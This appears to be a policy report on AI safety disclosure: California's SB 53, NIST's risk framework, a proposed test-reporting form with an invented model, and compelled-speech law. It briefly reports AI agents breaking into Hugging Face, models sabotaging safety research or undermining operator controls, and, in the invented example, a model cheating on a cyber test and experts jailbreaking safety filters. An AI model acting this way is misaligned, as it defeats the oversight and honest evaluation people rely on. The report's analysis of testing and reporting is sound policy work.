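Kolt and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might test less if they had to publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell analyze this incentive in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Suppose a test has a 70% chance of a reassuring result, worth $10 million in sales, and a 30% chance of an alarming one that would cost $30 million if made public. Testing earns the developer an average of $7 million if it can hide bad results, but loses it an average of $2 million (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30) if it must publish everything. A developer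 that had to publish and cared only about sales wouldn't run the test.

The example leaves out some good reasons to test anyway, such as fixing problems and avoiding lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell found that the disincentive to test disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause. But the example still shows why a law should require developers to run tests as well as report the results. The European code requires both, but the state laws let developers choose their own tests, so a developer that wanted to know less about its models' risks could commit to less testing.

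Reports may also turn into legal boilerplate. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the typical annual report of an American public company roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, to nearly 50,000 words. The reports also became more repetitive and less specific, and new legal and accounting requirements explained most of the extra length.

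An example closer to AI is AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published something, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) recounts, but much of it was vague. OpenAI's short document includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data", and Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services. Both can claim to have complied, but readers learn almost nothing about any particular model. A safety report could be just as uninformative if lawyers wrote it to meet a requirement as loose as "a summary of results".

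### Have disclosure laws worked in other fields?

Some disclosure laws have changed companies' behaviour a lot. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants, and larger suppliers have had to mail it directly. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts. They estimate that the mailing requirement cut total violations of drinking-water rules by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

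Where information appears can matter even when it is already public. Since 2010, American companies that own mines have had to include safety records in their financial reports, although those records were already available elsewhere. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the change reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%, and that productivity fell by about 0.9%.

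A well-known success of mandatory disclosure is now doubtful. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) linked the grades to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the data and found no convincing effect. A salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised admissions before the grades came in, so the later fall looked like a result of the grades.

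In all three of these cases, a government defined what counted as a violation or gave the grade. AI developers choose their own tests and grade the results themselves, so SB 53 is unlikely to produce a 40% fall. Drug trials are a closer comparison because the organisation that reports the result usually designed the trial. American law requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline, and 64% had reported at all. They blamed a lack of enforcement.

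Making researchers state their plans in advance may have had a bigger effect. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers generally didn't have to register their main measure publicly before the trial, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did (8%). Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain all of the fall. But if even half of it happened because researchers could no longer choose their measure after the trial, developers' safety claims should be subject to the same rule. Before running its tests, a developer could register them with a regulator, along with the scores that would worry it, without publishing anything dangerous.

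### California's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first allegation of a violation came within weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as sabotaging safety research. It claimed OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

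OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the system card. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-term independence and relied on substitute tests. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

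The law did some good here by making OpenAI defend its reading of its own promise in public and face a possible fine if that reading was wrong. But the dispute also gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises, because a developer that had promised only "appropriate safeguards" would have been much harder to accuse.

There is some evidence that the law has increased disclosure. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in America and Europe approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. But nobody can yet separate the law's effect from everything else that happened in 2026. The 2025 transparency index came out a month before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline.

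Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that transparency alone is too weak to be the national rule. It identifies four gaps in SB 53: nobody systematically checks that companies keep their promises, the promises don't have to meet any minimum standard, no agency can update the rules as the technology changes, and the government gets no emergency powers. The law wouldn't require a company to act even if it reported that a model on sale posed a serious catastrophic risk. The group also quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Newsom, which warns that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort public understanding, as tobacco companies did.

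The lack of checking is the most serious gap for the quality of reports. Without checks, enforcement depends largely on journalists, suspicious officials and employees who speak up. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees the law protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The group's other comparisons are out of date. It praised New York's RAISE Act for requiring reasonable safety protocols and banning the release of models with unreasonable risks, but the 2026 amendments replaced that version with one much like California's. Illinois has now passed the kind of audit requirement the group wanted.

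The case for keeping the law narrow is that nobody yet knows which safety rules work. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 should be judged by the value of the information it produces. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later decisions, but they want California to do more to evaluate models and to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. These positions are compatible, since bad information is of little use even to someone who wants no further regulation. A legislature that isn't ready to set safety standards can still require developers to report error margins, baselines and the model version tested.

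OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked for it to go further in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. That concern is fair for expensive requirements such as yearly audits, but less so for reporting rules, because a company that has already run a test can describe it with little extra work.

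On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations for new laws that would set safety and security standards, require continuing oversight of developers and prepare the state for emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). If the legislature passes them, these laws would address most of the gaps that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified.

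## How could a standard format be built on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?

The state laws require summaries of test results but don't provide a form for them. The obvious American starting point is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023 by NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The framework would give a report a sensible order, but it has no metrics, thresholds, or report form. NIST's later drafts supply some of what is missing.

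### What the framework contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work of handling AI risks into four functions:

- Map: work out what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test for those risks and keep track of them.
- Manage: decide which risks to reduce, how to reduce them and whether to go ahead.
- Govern: set the policies and responsibilities that the rest of the work depends on.

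A developer worried about cyberattacks, for example, would map who might use its model to attack whom, measure how well the model breaks into test networks, and manage the risk by adding filters or delaying release. Governing would include deciding in advance who can stop the release.

The framework is voluntary and covers organisations of every size and sector, so it has to be general. NIST splits each function into categories and subcategories, which mostly describe activities. For instance, one subcategory of Measure calls for an organisation to evaluate and document its system's security and resilience. A developer could do that with one weak test or a hundred strong ones, and the document could contain almost anything.

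NIST adapts the framework to particular uses through "profiles". It released the generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The profile lists 12 risks, including "CBRN information or capabilities" and "information security", which covers attacks on AI systems and the use of AI to attack others. It suggests actions for reducing each risk but doesn't provide a report form.

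The framework is also changing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026. Those subjects have little to do with tests for weapons or cyberattacks, so the four functions will probably still suit a safety report. But a form built on the framework should name the version it uses, because a new administration could order more changes.

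### What NIST's other documents add

Several of NIST's newer documents are closer to what a report needs, but most are still drafts:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Managing AI risks in general | In use since January 2023; under revision |
| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | In use since July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025; apparently still a draft |
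| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | First draft, January 2026; comments closed in March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published |
| AI 300-1 | Public documentation of models and datasets | First draft, July 2026; comments closed in September |
| "Zero draft" on testing | A general approach to testing AI systems | Outline in 2025 |

AI 800-1 has the most relevant subject. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) describes it as a set of best practices for developers to manage the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models to cause harm. This subject covers the weapons and cyber tests, and the jailbreaks that bypass a model's safeguards.

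AI 800-2 has the most relevant advice on method, covering how to choose and run a benchmark and how to analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and anticipates guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Until those appear, NIST has no equivalent advice for trials with people or for experts who search for jailbreaks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also left refusal tests and red-teaming out of its own best practices in July.

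AI 800-3 concerns error margins in benchmark results. A simple calculation treats each question in a benchmark as an equally informative sample. NIST tried generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for some questions being harder than others, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. In many cases, the method estimated the uncertainty more precisely. Most developers could start with a simpler method, since many reports still give no error margins.

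The draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the nearest thing to a form. It has eight main fields for describing a model: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identity is required. A more detailed default version recommends evaluation results but doesn't require them, and it makes outside testing, error margins and results under attack optional. A developer could therefore meet the standard with a document that contains no safety test results.

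The draft also defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes the filters around it. This makes the draft a poor fit for safety reports, because customers use the model and its filters together. NIST says methods for documenting whole systems are less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that many of the most serious risks come from how the parts interact, and it wants NIST to commit to covering whole systems in future work, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. By contrast, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked NIST to reconsider some fields in an earlier version because the information could be sensitive.

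Despite these problems, AI 300-1 has a useful provision that lets anyone write a profile that adds fields and makes optional ones compulsory. A group of developers, a regulator or a customer could write a profile for safety testing without waiting for NIST. The profile could also add a main field for safeguards, although that would go beyond the standard's design, which covers only the model.

### What CAISI does

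The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, wrote AI 800-2. It was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, and it seems to have changed its name again by October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and mentions an executive order requiring agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

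*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often gave it versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. It can also test models in classified settings. In May, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release.

This experience should make CAISI good at judging what a test report needs. But its guidelines are voluntary, and public reporting isn't among the five focus areas NIST (2026) listed for it in March. Those areas are spreading the use of AI in the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting AI from adversaries.

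### Building the form

The four functions can serve as the headings of a form. The fields below come from the information that readers need to interpret each kind of test:

| Function | Field | What the developer enters |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Threat | Who might misuse the model, and for what |
| | Intended use | Who the product is for, including people with good reasons to make similar requests |
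| | Worrying result | The score that would cause concern, and the date the developer chose it |
| Measure | Test | Its name and version, the number of tasks, the scoring rules and the exact model tested |
| | Elicitation | Prompts, tools, attempts, time and computing limits, and whether safeguards were on |
| | Baseline | Scores for people, other tools or older models, and how the developer obtained them |
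| | Result | The score under every condition tried, not only the best or worst |
| | Uncertainty | Error margins, grading mistakes, cheating, and signs that the model recognised the test |
| Manage | Safeguards | The protections in the released product |
| | Known weaknesses | Gaps in the test, unfixed jailbreaks, and incidents during testing |
| | Release decision | The risk assessment, the reasons for it, and what the company decided |
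| Govern | Who signed | The person responsible, and any serious disagreement inside the company |
| | Who checked | The outside testers, their access, time and funding, and what they concluded |

This layout separates measurement from the decision. Measure contains only what happened in the test, so a developer can't enter "low risk" as a test result. That assessment goes under Manage, with the reasons for it.

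The score that would count as worrying belongs under Map because the developer should choose it before testing. If the developer changed it afterwards, the form should show the old score, the new one and the reason.

Some answers will be too dangerous to publish. The developer could mark each field as public, available only to a named body, or withheld. Readers would then see which answers were withheld, whereas they might not notice an omission from a summary.

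For incidents during testing, the developer could draw on ten voluntary practices that NIST issued in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices cover AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. Recommended steps include notifying the government and confirming that the agents are contained before restarting them.

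### An invented example

Suppose a company is about to release Plover 2, an invented general-purpose assistant for the public and for businesses. The first half of its form covers Map and Measure. The ranges are 95% intervals. Unless the table gives another setting, the refusal and jailbreak tests use the same safeguards that customers get.

| Area | Threat and worrying result | Test and elicitation | Baseline | Result |
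|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Ordinary users who ask for harmful help. Under 95% of harmful requests handled safely, or over 2% of harmless ones refused. | 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless messages in English, one attempt each. An AI model graded the answers, and people rechecked every failure and a sample of the rest. | Plover 1 without filters: 95.5% of harmful requests handled safely, 0.9% of harmless ones refused | Without filters: 97.0% (96.2–97.7%) and 1.5% (1.1–2.1%). With filters: 99.2% (98.7–99.5%) and 2.6% (2.0–3.4%). |
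| CBRN: biology | A novice who wants to make a known pathogen. A score of 45% or more on the first attempt. | 200 open-ended laboratory questions, with safeguards removed, web search and five attempts each | 40 novices with web search: 24%. 12 specialists: 55%. | First attempt: 58% (51–65%). Best of five: 71% (64–77%). |
| Cyber | A criminal who gives the model a small company as a target and leaves it to work. 40% or more of attempts finished. | A simulated network with 25 steps and no defenders. 40 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, with cyber filters off. | Plover 1: 4 of 40 (10%). Estimated time for an expert: 15 hours. | 14 of 40, or 35% (22–50%) |
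| Jailbreaks | A skilled attacker who wants help with biological weapons. A universal jailbreak found in under 40 expert hours. | Three outside experts with ordinary user accounts, for 120 hours in total. 100 forbidden requests. | Plover 1: universal jailbreak found after 6 hours | One found after 70 hours. It worked on 76 requests at the first attempt (67–83%) and 91 within ten attempts (84–95%). |

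The second half covers Manage and Govern:

| Area | Safeguards | Known weaknesses | Assessment and decision | Who signed and who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Refusal training; filters for biology, chemistry and cyber | The filters block some pharmacists' questions. No tests in other languages. | Over-refusal is above the limit. Release now and retrain the filters within 60 days. | The head of safety signed. Nobody outside the company checked. |
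| CBRN: biology | Biology filter; account monitoring | No trial with people. No tests with images. | The model might significantly help novices. Release only with the biology filter on. | The chief scientist signed. An outside laboratory wrote 50 of the questions and had 15 working days to review the results. |
| Cyber | Cyber filters; advanced functions only for vetted users | No defenders in the test. The model cheated in two attempts, which count as failures. | The score is below the limit, but the error margin includes it. Release with the safeguards for a model above the limit. | The chief scientist signed. Outside testers repeated ten attempts. |
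| Jailbreaks | Output filter; account bans | After the fix, the original method works on 2 of 100 requests. The experts found a variant after 45 more hours, and it still works. | Monitoring detects the variant. Release while working on a fix. | The chief scientist signed, but the head of security wanted to wait. A government institute has the full details. |

Readers need to see the rows together because the decision on biology depends on the biology filter, and the jailbreak results show that three experts could get past that filter in 70 hours. A reader who saw only the biology row might think the filter had solved the problem.

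The cyber row shows why the error margin belongs next to the limit. Plover 2 finished 35% of attempts, below the limit of 40%. But a model with a true rate of 45% would score 35% or lower about 13% of the time. The company therefore treats Plover 2 as if it had crossed the limit, and readers can see why from the form.

A complete form would also have rows for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, even if the developer entered only "not tested" in some of them. It would still be only a few pages long, and the developer could put detailed methods in an appendix.

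### How do rival formats compare?

Several other groups have designed reporting formats, and each of them covers a different part of the problem:

| Format | What it describes | What a safety report could borrow | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | One model's test results | Visible blanks, and a way to challenge a claim | Detail about safeguards and jailbreaks |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results for thousands of models | Automatic comparison across sources | Anything nobody has published |
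| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | A company's practices | Questions about governance | Test results for each model |
| EU Model Documentation Form | One model's design, data and training | A list of who receives each answer | Results of safety tests |

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and introduces a short card that lists each score with its metric and prompting method. The paper's completed card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, has nothing under safety tests or outside risk assessments. Its card for a version of OLMo 2, an open model, has a single safety score of 80.6. The cards make it easy to see what is missing, but a single score can't show whether a model refuses too much or is easy to jailbreak.

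Evaluation Cards, a separate project with a similar name, collects results that others have already published. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. In 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

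Those findings strongly support a common form, but Reuel and colleagues doubt that more forms will work, because earlier checklists duplicated work and few developers adopted them. The team's software extracts the information automatically instead. This works well for benchmark scores, but it can't recover a worrying result that the developer never published, or how many hours an expert spent on a jailbreak, so developers will have to write those down themselves.

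The same project presents its records differently to researchers and policymakers, an approach that would suit safety reports too. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) proposed voluntary plain-language cards that government bodies could adapt to their needs. If a developer produced the plain version from the same form as the technical one, the two would be less likely to conflict.

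The OECD launched the Hiroshima Process reporting framework in February 2025 to follow up a code of conduct agreed by the G7. Companies answer open questions on topics such as how they identify risks and organise oversight, and the OECD publishes the answers. These are useful background for the Govern function, but they describe the company as a whole, so a reader can't use them to compare two models.

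The EU's Model Documentation Form, part of the code of practice's transparency chapter, covers subjects such as a model's size, training data and energy use. It specifies whether each answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or businesses that build on the model. Developers report safety tests in the separate Model Report. STREAM is more detailed than any of these formats for chemical and biological benchmarks.

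### What would standardisation gain and lose?

A standard format would mainly help customers compare results, because they could at least see when two scores came from different conditions. It would also make omissions obvious and could save developers work. Amironesei and Dunietz report that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect standard documentation to take less time and expertise to write and read.

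But a common form doesn't by itself make the numbers comparable. Two refusal rates from tests of unequal difficulty would appear in the same column, and readers might trust the comparison more than they should. Each area therefore needs a shared test alongside the developer's own.

Shared tests become less useful over time. A law that had named the two cyber benchmarks OpenAI has since retired would now require developers to report useless scores. A standard format should therefore keep the same fields but allow the tests to change. When a shared test is due for replacement, developers could run both the old and new versions for one release so that readers can connect the old results to the new ones.

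Developers may also optimise for whatever the form measures. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of 100 questions, and a model's true score is 52%. It would score below 50% on a single test about 31% of the time. If the developer ran five such tests, with new questions each time, and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below 50% about 84% of the time. The form should therefore require developers to report every run.

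Hidden questions also make it harder for developers to train their models on the test. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that grades models on data only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The same approach could work for refusals if a government body kept thousands of requests private and published only the scores. It would work less well for jailbreaks, because experts can invent attacks that aren't on any list.

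A standard can also narrow what developers look for. If the form lists four risk areas, a company may put less effort into looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet. An open field for other serious risks would help a little, but companies could leave it blank. Whoever maintains the form will need to add areas as evidence of new risks appears.

### Who should maintain the form?

NIST is the natural candidate to develop a standard format because it has the framework, the drafts and CAISI's testing experience. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that NIST's consortium of outside organisations has one group that will develop templates for documenting AI tests and another on chemical and biological security. But NIST hasn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges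 with new name, scope and call for members*. A reporting standard would be more credible if outsiders could see who had asked for a field to be removed.

NIST plans to submit the final draft of AI 300-1 to a standards organisation rather than maintain it itself, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). The organisation could then develop it into a voluntary standard. The intended route leads to an international committee, where NIST would be one of many participants. This would protect the standard from sudden changes by one government and make it easier to use in several countries. However, international committees usually take years to agree, while the best models' cyber abilities have been doubling in months.

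Industry can move faster. On 1 December 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and risk definitions developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, has built the risk definitions into a public safety index that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. The index could provide a shared test for the refusals row. But companies that sell AI shouldn't make the final decision about which of their weaknesses a report includes.

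The work should probably be split. An international standard could contain the fields, which should change slowly. CAISI or a similar public body could publish a list of current tests and update it every few months, with advice from developers, outside testers and customers. It should publish the reasons for each change and keep old versions available.

### Should laws refer to it?

Some laws already refer to NIST's work. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, can give a defence to a company that finds a violation through its own review and substantially follows the latest version of AI 600-1. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. If the form became such a standard, those developers would have to address it, even though using it would be voluntary.

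A legislature that went further and required the standard by law would have to choose which version. Naming a dated version gives companies certainty, but the law becomes outdated when the tests change. Requiring the latest version keeps the law current, but it lets whoever maintains the standard change companies' legal duties without a vote. Organisations that publish international standards also usually charge for copies, and people should be able to read the law for free.

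It would be safer for the law to list the essential fields, such as the model version, the baseline, the error margin, the worrying result and the outside checks. A regulator could then adopt a dated version of the form after public comment and update it as needed. New York's new office might be able to do this under its existing rule-making power, and the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official set the format nationally.

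Filling in the form shouldn't protect a company from liability for the harm its model causes. A company could complete every field accurately and still release a dangerous model. It would make more sense to treat a company that used the form honestly as having met its duty to report, while still holding it responsible for its decision to release the model.

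## Is a duty to publish test results compelled speech?

A duty to publish test results is almost certainly compelled speech, but that doesn't make it unconstitutional. American courts apply one of three tests to laws that require companies to publish information. The most lenient is easy to pass and the strictest is nearly impossible, so the choice of test usually decides the case. The closest case so far concerns a California law on AI training data, and the most important recent ruling concerns greenhouse gases. Both cases are still at an early stage.

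### Why a required report counts as speech

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, and the Supreme Court has long held that it also limits the government's power to compel speech. In 1943, the Court ruled that public schools couldn't force children to salute the flag. Companies have speech rights too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) starts from the rule that requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech.

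American companies have to publish ingredients, side effects and financial results. Courts uphold these duties largely because they give commercial speech, such as advertising, less protection than political speech. Much of the legal argument is therefore about what counts as commercial speech.

Commercial speech usually means speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, such as "Tomatoes, $2 a pound". Following *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), courts also consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Required disclosures fit these criteria awkwardly, because a list of side effects doesn't propose a sale, and the company would often prefer not to publish it.

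### The three tests

Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the tests like this:

| Test | What it covers | What the law must do to pass | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zauderer review | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Be reasonably related to a substantial government interest, without being unjustified or unduly burdensome | The law survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny (the *Central Hudson* test) | Other regulation of commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest, and be no more extensive than necessary | Hard to predict |
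| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of other speech | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it | The law fails |

The lenient test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer named Zauderer. He advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure.

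Suppose a state makes bakeries publish how much salt is in their bread. Under Zauderer review, the state would probably win easily, because the amount of salt is a fact that customers have an obvious reason to care about. Under intermediate scrutiny, a judge would want evidence that publishing the figures helps people, and might ask whether the state needs figures for every loaf.

Under strict scrutiny, the judge would also ask whether the state could reach the same goal without making anyone speak. The state could test the bread and publish the results itself, or pay bakeries to label their bread voluntarily. Such an alternative nearly always exists, which is one reason laws that compel speech rarely survive strict scrutiny.

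Courts disagree about when the lenient test applies. Some use it for almost any factual disclosure about a product, and have upheld cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. Others treat it as an exception and apply *Central Hudson* if a disclosure doesn't qualify. Still others skip the question by applying *Central Hudson* first and upholding the law if it passes.

A minority of judges, and some of the businesses that challenge these laws, would apply the lenient test only to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, as in Zauderer. If a bakery had never misled anyone about salt, a required salt disclosure would then face the stricter test. This view is reasonable, because the Supreme Court has never applied the lenient test in any other setting. But if it prevailed, it could put many ordinary product labels in legal doubt.

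### How the lenient test became narrower

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices, one of which told clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The information was accurate, but the Court refused to apply the lenient test, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies can now argue that even a true statement is too controversial for that test.

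The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since treated scientific disputes, as well as political ones, as controversial. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have rejected cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risks.

The glyphosate case, *Nawg v. Rob Bonta*, also shows that a disclosure law can fail without strict scrutiny. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and found that California had less burdensome ways to spread its message than making sellers spread it. Judge Schroeder dissented. She thought the trial court should at least consider California's newest version of the warning, and pointed out that the Supreme Court had given no guidance on compelled speech in consumer protection. The majority had relied on an opinion about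 access to abortion, not consumer products.

### Two rulings against required reports

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked two California laws that required online companies to write reports. In both cases it decided that the reports weren't commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

The first law, AB 587, made large social media companies report to the state twice a year on how they moderated hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They had to say whether and how their terms of service defined and addressed each category, and give statistics on the posts they had flagged. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) counts at least 161 separate disclosures in the original law.

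X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued. The trial judge allowed the law under the lenient test, but the appeals court reversed the decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2024) quotes the court's reasons. The reports didn't propose a transaction and weren't advertisements, and the companies had no economic motive for writing them. Above all, companies had to describe their practices in the state's terms, which would reveal their opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". Even a company that reported having no definition of hate speech would reveal a view about whether it should have one.

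Someone has to decide what hate speech is before counting the posts that contain it, and the state had chosen the categories. This weakens the argument that the number of posts a company removed last year is a fact about its service. The court suggested that a company's existing terms of service and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but it objected to making companies give their opinions about those policies and their reasons for them.

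At the hearing, Judge Anthony Johnstone pressed California on whether its argument would also let it make the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s opinion page explain its plans for ideological balance, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *9th Circuit* (2024). The group had filed a brief supporting X.

The second law, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, required businesses to assess how each online service that children were likely to use might expose them to harmful content, and to take steps to reduce the risk. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out that the law didn't define harm. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement made businesses "opine on" the risk as well as reduce it. The court applied the First Amendment even though businesses had to give the assessments to the attorney general only on request and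 didn't have to publish them. A legislature therefore can't avoid First Amendment review just by keeping a required report confidential.

Both laws required companies to judge other people's lawful speech. A company that called an article harmful to children would have a reason to hide the article, so the duty to report could pressure companies to censor, unlike a duty to report how much salt is in bread.

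### Disclosure laws that survived

The Ninth Circuit has upheld other disclosure laws. In 2019, a year after *NIFLA*, it applied the lenient test to an ordinance in Berkeley, California, that required shops to warn customers that carrying a mobile phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The court acknowledged that people disagreed about the dangers of this radiation, but found that the ordinance didn't force shops "to take sides in a heated political controversy".

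That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the glyphosate ruling, since scientists disagreed in both cases. One possible difference is that the phone warning accurately described the federal guidelines whether or not the radiation was dangerous, while a cancer warning implies that the danger is real.

The court has also upheld a disclosure law on drug pricing, probably the Oregon law it ruled on in 2025. That law requires drug companies to report large price increases to the state and explain what contributed to them. If that is the law the court upheld, a law can require some explanation along with the numbers, at least when the subject is the price of the company's own product.

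Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be making a distinction they haven't stated. Judges tend to uphold disclosures that tell people how a product works, but are more suspicious of those that suggest the product is harmful or undercut the company's own message. This distinction explains many of the results, but the phone warning is an obvious exception because it was upheld even though it suggested a possible danger. The distinction is also not a formal rule, so a lawyer can't rely on it in court.

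### Greenhouse gas reports: *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (No. 25-5327). The ruling is useful because the same judges considered three kinds of disclosure and reached different conclusions about them.

The first law, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions in three "scopes". For a bakery chain, Scope 1 would include emissions from burning gas in its ovens, and Scope 2 would cover those from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 would cover nearly all other emissions connected to its products, such as those from growing the wheat. The second law, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.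 The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

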